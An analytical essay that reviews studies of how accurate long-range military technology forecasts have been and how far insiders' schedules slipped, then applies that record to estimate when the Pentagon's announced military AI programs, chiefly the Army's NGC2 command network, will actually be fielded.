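Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked predictions that American writers made in the 1990s about war in 2020. Kott was then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director. Their sources were a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army study group, and a 1991 novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They dropped predictions that were too vague to check or that concerned only naval or air operations. They also removed the writers' qualifiers, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will happen". That left 81 predictions, including one that front-line troops would use palm-sized drones to see several hundred yards ahead.

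Ten senior scientists on the Army's civilian staff, each with at least 20 years' experience, scored the statements in the fields they knew. They made 637 ratings on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing rating and gave special weight to those who knew the subject best. The average score was 0.76, but it varied widely by type of technology.

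| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

The 38 statements in the first three rows averaged 0.87 and the other 43 averaged 0.65. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

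The bottom row, which covers lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored low partly because the forecasters disagreed about both. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected none on any ground or air platform. They disagreed about lasers in the same way. At most one side of each disagreement could be right, so the row's nine statements could not have averaged more than 0.78 however the technology turned out.

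### Existing is not the same as fielded

Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a finished system that had passed its tests (readiness level 8), a company offered it for sale, or a military was using it, even experimentally. They chose this rule to judge forecasts of technology separately from forecasts of politics, since militaries often field a technology only when they need it.

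Meeting the rule is much easier than fielding a technology. A 1996 prediction that hypersonic gliders would exist by 2020 would have been right because of Russia's Avangard, although the US Army was still years from fielding Dark Eagle. Similarly, the Zeus laser, which cleared mines in Iraq, would count as an available laser weapon.

Some of the forecasts were also easy. One, from O'Hanlon's 2000 book, was that a drone would carry a laser for marking targets. A Predator had already done this over Serbia in June 1999.

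Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists Kott and Perconti's study among several that are hard to learn from, because long-range forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and nobody asked a comparison group the same questions at the time. Without that comparison, a score of 0.76 could reflect skilled forecasters or easy questions.

The raters also worked for the Army, which had paid for research on many of these technologies. Kott and Perconti used the result to argue that long-range forecasts can guide such research. Using raters from outside the Army would have removed doubts about their impartiality. Kott and Perconti thought it was a bigger problem that there was no count of technologies that arrived without being predicted. A forecaster who names ten technologies and gets eight right looks 80 percent accurate, even if the most important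 technology was not on the list.

Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, told a NATO audience that accuracy was "76% or better", depending on the definition. In 2018 their most generous definition, which counted statements that pointed to a promising and still active line of research, had given 89 percent. A railgun forecast could have passed that test in 2018, because the Navy did not stop funding the gun until 2021. In the same NATO series, Connable (2026) argued in *Betting on blue* that the evidence available for forecasting what armies should buy for land warfare is inadequate.

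### Scoring the date

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as correct if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts were.

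The work grew out of studies that the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, did for the Pentagon. According to New Space Economy, the largest, in 2012, covered 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. The analysts judged 2,092 specific enough to assess but could verify only 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be right.

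An older study falls between these results. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002), a panel of eight experts judged the list. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45 percent of the innovations had happened. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 percent.

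Broad wording helped some of the forecasts rate well. One of the four best-rated was that lasers would have many uses, from measuring and welding to destroying targets in defense. Lasers did have many uses by 2000, but no army had equipped regular units with one that could shoot down a missile. One of the four worst-rated forecasts was for inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based missile defense.

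| Study | Forecasts | Correct if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | The technology existed anywhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Albright | 100 on all fields, 33 years ahead | The panel's average rating was good | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | The event came within 30% of the period | About 38% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, more than 10 years ahead | The event came within 30% of the period | 14% |

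These results can all be true because it is easier to predict whether a technology will exist by a given date than to predict when it will arrive. Suppose a forecaster in 1996 predicted a technology for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as correct, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because they accept only arrival dates from about 2013 to 2027. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

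The scoring rules probably do not explain the whole gap, since most long-range forecasts missed even a generous 14-year window. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit, and their sources may have made easier predictions.

In these studies, information technology was easier to forecast than other fields. Albright's panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but no more than half in any other field, including defense. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others but could not explain why. The cost and performance of computing have followed unusually steady trends, which makes them easier to extrapolate.

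Some weapons show steady trends too. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, compared weapons from bows to tanks by the energy they could direct at a target each second for every kilogram of weight. That measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and has doubled about every 15 years since. This trend can suggest how powerful a gun might be in 2040, but not whether a navy will have a railgun on a ship by then. Kott also argues that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems was decades away.

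### Are forecasters usually too optimistic?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Mullins (2018) found the same in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a follow-up study of 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, many of them about population, energy or the economy. Both results challenge the common belief that forecasters nearly always expect too much too soon.

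Mullins measured the error as the gap between the predicted date and the date the event happened, which leaves out events that have not happened. If 100 events are predicted and 30 come early, 30 come late and 40 never come, early and late errors look equally common, even though 70 of the 100 forecasts were too optimistic.

Open Philanthropy, which funded the follow-up study, also advised against drawing major conclusions from it. One reason was that the method treated every statement as a forecast of when something would first happen, even those not about timing. The finding is better evidence about forecasts in general than about weapon programs, whose managers have a stake in the date.

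### Insiders' promises

The next table lists the first dated promise that officials, officers or contractors made for each event in the cases above. It leaves out vague statements such as "within a few years", and it leaves out revised dates so that a program with many delays does not count several times. It also leaves out the goals for uncrewed vehicles and aircraft that Congress set in 2000, because Congress was not running the programs. A plus sign means that the event had not happened by December 5, 2026. The ratios use unrounded years.

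| Date of promise | Promise | Years promised | Years taken | Slip ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1978 | Pentagon: F-117 operational | 4.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 | Late |
| Oct. 1997 | Air Force: Airborne Laser destroys a missile | 4.7 | 12.3 | 2.6 | Late |
| Oct. 1997 | Air Force: three Airborne Lasers ready for operations | 8.7 | 29.1+ | 3.3+ | Missed, cancelled |
| July 2000 | Air Force officers: Predator fires a live missile | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Early |
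| July 2000 | Cassidy, General Atomics: the same | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | Late |
| Oct. 2002 | Tether, DARPA: powerful laser small enough for a helicopter | 5.5 | 24.1+ | 4.4+ | Missed |
| Dec. 2002 | Air Force: laser tested aboard a C-130 in flight | 3.6 | 6.6 | 1.8 | Late |
| Dec. 2002 | Army: mobile chemical laser in the field | 4.6 | 24.0+ | 5.2+ | Missed, never funded |
| March 2006 | Pentagon: TacSat-2 launched | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Early |
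| March 2006 | Pentagon: TacSat-3 launched | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 | Late |
| March 2006 | Pentagon: TacSat-4 launched | 2.1 | 5.5 | 2.6 | Late |
| 2014 | Navy: railgun fired from a ship | 2.0 | 12.4+ | 6.2+ | Missed, cancelled |
| 2014 | Morrison, Navy: full-scale deployment of ship lasers begins | 6.0 | 12.4+ | 2.1+ | Missed |
| July 2017 | Boucher, Navy: railgun reaches its firing rate and barrel life | Just over 2 | 9.4+ | 4+ | Missed, cancelled |
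| Aug. 2018 | Navy: MQ-25 in service | 5.9 | 8.3+ | 1.4+ | Missed |
| March 2019 | Army: first Dark Eagle battery | 4.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 | Late |
| Aug. 2023 | Hicks, Pentagon: thousands of Replicator drones | 2.0 | Secret | Unknown | Missed |
| April 2024 | Space Force: Victus Haze launched on short notice | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Late |

The ten promises known to have come true have a median slip ratio of 1.8. Including the seven that have not come true puts the median between 2.3 and 2.6, regardless of when, or whether, they do. Replicator is excluded from both calculations because its delivery dates are secret.

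Seven of the 18 promises were that equipment would be in service, and the other 11 were mostly for tests and launches. None of the seven came true on time, and only two, for the F-117 and Dark Eagle, are known to have come true at all.

Under Fye and colleagues' 30 percent rule, a forecast passes if its slip ratio is between 0.7 and 1.3. The F-117 and the Air Force officers' plan for the Predator pass, but TacSat-2 launched slightly too early to pass. Two of the 17 promises with a ratio therefore pass, or 12 percent, compared with about 38 percent of the forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored over similar periods.

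These promises are not a random sample, because they come from technologies that were hyped or otherwise well known. Three come from one enthusiastic 2002 magazine article, but without them the median would still be between 2.2 and 2.6. At least one recent program moved faster than planned. The Air Force signed production contracts for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft four months early.

Revised dates usually missed by fewer years than the first dates, but the misses were not usually smaller relative to the time promised. Some later dates for Dark Eagle and the Airborne Laser had higher slip ratios than the first ones.

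Other promises are not yet due.

| Promise | Due |
|---|---|
| Birchenough, Space Force: short-notice launch capability | End of 2026 |
| Hegseth, Pentagon: tens of thousands of small attack drones | End of 2026 |
| British government: DragonFire on Royal Navy ships | End of 2027 |
| Yelverton, Army: first LOCUST X3 laser with soldiers | Spring 2028 |
| Dodd, Pentagon: laser weapons fielded at scale | March 2029 |

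### Why insiders promise too much

Lin (2026) points out in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that a program manager's first concern is keeping the program alive. Programs compete for the same money, so a manager who is frank about problems may lose funding to one who is not. The Airborne Laser fits this explanation because the Air Force set dates for barely tested technology partly to win a larger budget.

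In one case, Cassidy, whose company made the Predator drone, promised a much shorter schedule for arming it than Air Force officers with less to gain did, and the officers' schedule proved accurate. But his estimate may have covered only the engineering, not the legal reviews that slowed the work.

Managers can also be sincerely wrong. People tend to plan around the best case and ignore how long similar projects took, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Lin adds that people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome news and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome news. Military culture may strengthen the habit because it prizes not giving up. Lin cites a RAND study of Future Combat Systems, on which the Army spent at least $19 billion. The study found that managers believed they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

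Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a wrong forecast was a sincere mistake or a sales pitch. General Lozano seems to have had little budget motive to oversell Dark Eagle in his March 2026 forecast, because the Army had already bought the battery and a wrong date would soon embarrass him. Lin's evidence of overselling is mostly praise such as "game-changing", which shows enthusiasm but not inaccurate dates. But one of his older examples includes a date. In 1961 the Army's research director told Congress that Nike Zeus was the only missile defense that could be working within the next decade. In 1975 the Army opened a single site, which used later missiles, and closed it within months.

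Many schedules also assume that no test will fail. If a program needs five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. A manager could be right about every step and still miss the final date two times out of three. Finishing one step early seldom makes up for a delay in another, because the test range or the factory may not be free until the planned date. The Army's 2021 promise for Dark Eagle depended on such a run of successes. Morrison said his date for ship lasers held only if all went well, but readers tend to forget that condition.

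### Targets and outside forecasters

Program managers can reply that an ambitious date is meant to get work done and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Lin accepts part of this argument, since a military that expected every new technology to fail would never try one. The F-117 reached the field exceptionally fast even though it missed its ambitious date, and a more comfortable date might have encouraged delay. But the Airborne Laser had an ambitious date too, so tight deadlines don't reliably speed up programs.

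The reply also fails once Congress, the armed services or allies plan around the date. A program could give its engineers a target and publish a separate forecast with a probability, but contractors might then work to the later date. Lin recommends independent technical reviews throughout a program and releasing money as the technology is shown to work.

Outside forecasters have sometimes done better, as the Congressional Research Service did on Dark Eagle, but they have also been too optimistic in some cases and too skeptical in others. The two directed-energy weapons that Zimet and Mann thought closest to deployment never reached the field. GAO criticized the GPS satellite program in 1977 partly because its users had not formally established that they needed it, but the armed forces now depend on GPS.

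The best evidence on outside forecasters comes from politics and world affairs. According to Open Philanthropy, ordinary participants in a large forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock did no better than chance at picking the likelier answer about a year before a question closed. "Superforecasters", a small group with the best records, did much better, and were about as accurate then as four months before the close. But most of the forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study of experts, accuracy fell toward chance at about five years, though by less than many people assume.

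Outsiders may be better at forecasting when weapons will be fielded than at forecasting elections, because they can look up how long similar programs took. But insiders hear first about problems such as a faulty booster or a late supplier. A fair comparison would ask both groups to forecast, with probabilities, when the same weapons would be fielded, before anyone knew the outcome. None of the studies above did that.

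## What the record implies for forecasts of military AI

Forecasters can run that comparison for military AI because officials have set dates for it between 2026 and 2032. The record of older weapons is a better guide to some of these dates than to others. Office chatbots spread like commercial software, but the Air Force has to build and test a drone before the drone can fight beside a crewed jet.

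### The dates officials have set

In the Department of Defense memo *Army Transformation and Acquisition Reform*, dated April 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to field uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026 and to "enable AI-driven command and control" at theater, corps and division headquarters by 2027. These are two of the memo's earliest deadlines. A division has more than 10,000 soldiers, a corps commands several divisions, and a theater headquarters directs Army forces across a region.

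The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, also signed by Hegseth, started seven projects. They include GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Military users had six months to demonstrate each project. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release.

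The Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in September 2026, is meant to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Owen West and Max Strasiser, the two officials setting it up, have promised initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. Creating such a command requires a law from Congress, but they wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

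The Army has the most detailed schedule, for a network called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). NGC2 is replacing separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace and, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), lets every level from soldier to corps run AI. It has four parts: communication links, computers, shared data and applications. III Armored Corps began receiving only the links and computers in September 2026, while I Corps, which covers the Pacific, was due to start receiving all four parts in October (Lawrence 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*).

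| Source of the date | Promise | Due | What would fulfill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth, April 2025 | Uncrewed systems in every Army division | End of 2026 | Every division has them, with or without AI |
| Hegseth, April 2025 | AI-driven command and control at three levels of headquarters | "By 2027" | Unclear, because he specified neither the number of headquarters nor the AI's tasks |
| Hegseth, January 2026 | Users demonstrate all seven AI projects | July 9, 2026 | Seven demonstrations, which need not be public |
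| Hegseth, January 2026 | Newest commercial models in service | 30 days after each release | Staff can use the model by that day |
| Army, June 2026 | NGC2 links two divisions | End of 2026 | The divisions exchange data through it |
| Army, October 2026 | NGC2 across I Corps | End of September 2027 | The whole corps has all four parts |
| West and Strasiser, November 2026 | Autonomous Warfare Command initially operational | October 1, 2027 | The Pentagon declares it |
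| Army, as GAO reported in August 2026 | NGC2 in 11 divisions and four corps | End of September 2032 | All 15 formations have all four parts |

The June target comes from *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end* (Williams, 2026). The October target is tentative. In *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026), Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, who commands I Corps, said that the speed depended on resources and "that's not in my job jar".

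Outside forecasts are harder to score. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined that the Pentagon would start contracting directly with the leading AI company in late 2026, and that bureaucracy would slow the integration. The contracts came sooner, in mid-2025, when the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic (Sullivan 2026, *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*). Whether integration has been slow depends on what counts as integration.

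### Four layers of integration

Office and analysis software is the easiest layer to forecast. The best comparison is GenAI.mil, where the delay came before the purchase and the software then spread within months. Lasers and missiles are poor comparisons because office software runs on computers that staff already have. Approval takes most of the time, especially on classified networks, which makes the 30-day goal for new models doubtful. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk on February 27, 2026. In September its technology chief said the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company and would move the rest by the end of the month, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). On that schedule, replacing one supplier took about seven months. Updating an existing supplier's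 model should be easier, but 30 days is only about a seventh of that time.

Maven is the closest case for decision support inside command staffs, and it took about six years to go from labelling video to acknowledged use in choosing targets. Israel moved faster in Gaza. Sullivan reports that two AI tools, Lavender and Habsora, helped its forces go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Outsiders cannot check how accurate those identifications were, but the increase is evidence that a staff at war can reorganize around software quickly.

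Unlike Maven, NGC2 also needs new equipment. The network it replaces began reaching units in 2004, and the Army is still removing it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that an Army official described a 30-month plan for the removal. Some NGC2 hardware struggled in the heat during a July exercise in the Mojave Desert. A forecast for NGC2 should therefore allow for some of the delays that hardware programs face.

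Forecasts for autonomous weapons need at least three comparisons, because an average would fit none of them. Software added to a cheap drone that soldiers already fly resembles Ukraine's self-guiding drones, which took about a year to field. A new aircraft resembles the MQ-25, which is still not in service more than five years after its demonstration. An armed ground robot resembles the unmanned combat vehicles that Congress wanted by 2015. The Air Force's drone wingmen need two comparisons, since the aircraft resembles the MQ-25 and the separately purchased mission software is closer to Maven.

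None of the 12 technologies is a good match for AI in nuclear warning or command. An analyst can discard a false detection in drone video, but a false missile warning might leave a president minutes to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Software that helps warning staff sort sensor data could still spread much as Maven did.

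Letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch would be more a political choice than a technical one. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The armed forces also replace nuclear command equipment slowly. The US Air Force, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019 in a system that carried messages to its nuclear forces. The public part of Hegseth's strategy set no date for AI in nuclear command, but the strategy also has classified annexes. The older cases do not support a numerical estimate of how long AI would take to reach nuclear command.

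### Will AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the technology's own progress will. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that developing AI methods, building products and adopting them happen at different speeds, and that the large economic and social effects would take decades.

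Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that military AI is different because early adopters gain an advantage over rivals, taxpayers and civilians in war zones suffer the consequences of mistakes, and secrecy hides poor performance. He sees military AI "in a full sprint" while civilian institutions move slowly. But as he acknowledges, Narayanan and Kapoor also treat military AI as an exception that needs its own analysis, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

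The older cases count against part of Sullivan's explanation. Hypersonic missile programs also involved rivalry with China and Russia, public money and secrecy, yet one of them, Dark Eagle, took 15 years. Those conditions help explain why governments start so many weapon projects, including ones that fail, but not why chatbots spread quickly and missiles do not.

Commercial supply should speed up the fielding of office software most, command software less, and weapons least. A staff officer can use a chatbot almost as the company sells it, and in May 2026 the Pentagon cleared eight companies to run AI on classified networks, according to Fudan University. Electric lasers also had commercial suppliers, but the Army could buy only the fiber laser itself and then had to turn it into a weapon that worked in the desert.

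Better models help where accuracy was the obstacle, as it was for Maven in snow, but they would have done little for the MQ-25's wiring tests. New models also create work because, as Lugo and Davis point out, rapid changes in AI models and tools reset the baseline and call for continuous validation. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, software that detects vehicles should become reliable well before software that plans a campaign, and Agent Network covers planning as well as strikes. The Pentagon is already working on a tool that uses AI agents to offer commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

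Wartime demand is a weaker argument for fast fielding than it seems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Central Command's use of Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, as proof that AI is now central to American warfighting. According to Sullivan, the military used Claude less than 24 hours after the Pentagon had labelled its maker a risk. Commanders evidently valued the tool, but it was already installed, whereas the same war did not lead to a working laser in time.

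The argument for expecting slow adoption is that testing, classified data, trust, doctrine and procurement will delay AI as they delayed other systems. Hegseth is trying to remove some of these obstacles. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he told the department that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Waivers can save substantial time, since legal reviews took up about a third of the work of arming the Predator. But GAO's review of fast-track programs found that skipping paperwork did not speed up weapons with immature technology.

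Data has been a persistent problem. A Pentagon memo of May 2021 required the services to keep catalogs of their data. In January 2026 Hegseth gave them 30 days to deliver those catalogs, as part of an AI strategy that Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called the third in four years. GAO also found that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The shortage could delay a program that needs the office's advice, or speed up one whose managers go ahead without it.

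Changing doctrine may be the slowest part of fielding military AI. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that armed forces adopt an innovation more slowly when it costs more and when they have to reorganize more to use it. By that argument, an army should adopt an office chatbot faster than NGC2, because the chatbot is cheap and requires little reorganization, while NGC2 requires a division to change how it fights. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested the NGC2 prototype, called it "functional but not optimized" and said his soldiers would spend the next year refining how they fight with it (Terrill 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*).

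### A worked forecast

In April 2025, Hegseth ordered AI-driven command and control "by 2027," which gave the Army roughly two years, or 2.7 on a generous reading that puts the deadline at the end of 2027. He did not say how many headquarters he meant, so a forecast of whether the Army will meet the deadline depends on how many the forecaster assumes.

On a broad reading, all 11 divisions and four corps need the full system. GAO reported in August 2026 that the Army tentatively aims to finish this by the end of fiscal 2032, 7.4 years after Hegseth's order. Even if the Army meets that goal, the slip ratio will be 2.8. The goal may be optimistic. Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who runs the program, wants to reach every division within five years, but he told Breaking Defense that such an effort has traditionally taken seven to ten. He plans to equip two or three divisions a year (ExecutiveGov's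 *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions*), and at that pace 11 divisions would take about four to five and a half years. GAO found that the Army had not taken steps that would help it judge whether the system can scale.

A narrow reading is closer to the promises in the older record, most of which concerned a first test or a first unit. Suppose it requires I Corps headquarters and at least two division headquarters to have all four parts of NGC2, with authority to use them in operations. The calculation then has four steps:

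1. Of the 17 older promises with a known slip ratio, ten came true, or 59 percent. This allows for promises that nobody kept.
2. By the end of 2027 the Army will have used all the promised time. Only two of the ten kept promises had come true by that point, so the probability is 0.2 × 59 percent, or 12 percent.
3. The layer justifies a higher share of kept promises. NGC2 has a committed buyer and a prototype that has worked at division scale, and the Army can field it in parts. The calculation assumes 90 percent.
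4. The program has also moved forward since 2025, so the clock can restart on October 13, 2026, when McFarlane discussed the date for I Corps. He had just under a year. The same ten ratios still apply, because revised dates in the older programs did not usually have smaller ones.

| By the end of | Older record only | With 90 percent of promises kept | With the clock restarted as well |
|---|---|---|---|
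| 2027 | 12% | 18% | 27% |
| 2028 | 18% | 27% | 63% |
| 2029 | 24% | 36% | 81% |
| 2030 | 35% | 54% | 90% |

The last column is the best of the three because it uses the most recent information, but it depends heavily on the 90 percent, which is a judgment. If the share stayed at 59 percent, the last column would be 18, 41, 53 and 59 percent. The share was lower still, two in seven, for promises that equipment would be in service.

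The Army asked for $904 million for NGC2 in fiscal 2027, enough to give two divisions the full system, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line Consolidation In FY ‘27*. The estimate for 2028 should rise if Congress provides the money and fall if the Army drops one of the system's four parts. Officials said in July that some of the system might not move forward (DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026)).

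On the broad reading, the chance of success by the end of 2027 is close to zero because the budget request covers only two divisions. The Army has about an 18 percent chance of meeting its 2032 goal on time, which is the same 90 percent multiplied by the share of kept promises that were on time, two in ten.

### Questions that can be settled

A probability forecast is useful only if people who disagree beforehand would agree afterwards on what happened. The questions in the left column of the table fail this test; the first is adapted from Hegseth's strategy.

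| Nobody could settle this | Outsiders could settle this |
|---|---|
| Will AI "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade"? | Before October 1, 2028, will the Army or GAO state publicly that I Corps headquarters and at least two division headquarters have all four parts of NGC2 and may use them in operations? |
| Will the United States use autonomous weapons by 2030? | Before January 1, 2030, will the US government confirm that an American weapon used machine learning to choose and attack a vehicle or person that no human had selected? |
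| Will AI be part of nuclear command by 2030? | Before January 1, 2030, will the US government publicly reject the 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons? |

The question about autonomous weapons fails because the Phalanx gun has met one common definition of them since 1980. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a definition that is based on how a system behaves and covers only weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. The version on the right takes the same approach. The nuclear question on the left fails because the answer would probably be secret. Its replacement is about a narrower event, a change in public policy, which might never happen even if AI spread through the warning system.

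Some forecasting questions are easy to settle but measure little about capability. The Pentagon sets the conditions for declaring the Autonomous Warfare Command initially operational, so it can make that declaration on October 1, 2027, whatever the command can do by then. A better question would be whether the command had directed drones in a real operation.

The NGC2 question also needs rules for ambiguous outcomes. A delivery of only two parts, like III Armored Corps's, should count as a no. If the Army renames the system, the successor should count, since the Pentagon has renamed or replaced several programs described above. If the Army and GAO publish nothing, the answer should be no, so the answer depends partly on disclosure. Under the assumptions in the last column of the forecast table, the probability of a yes is about 54 percent, minus a little for the chance that the Army fields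 the system without announcing it.
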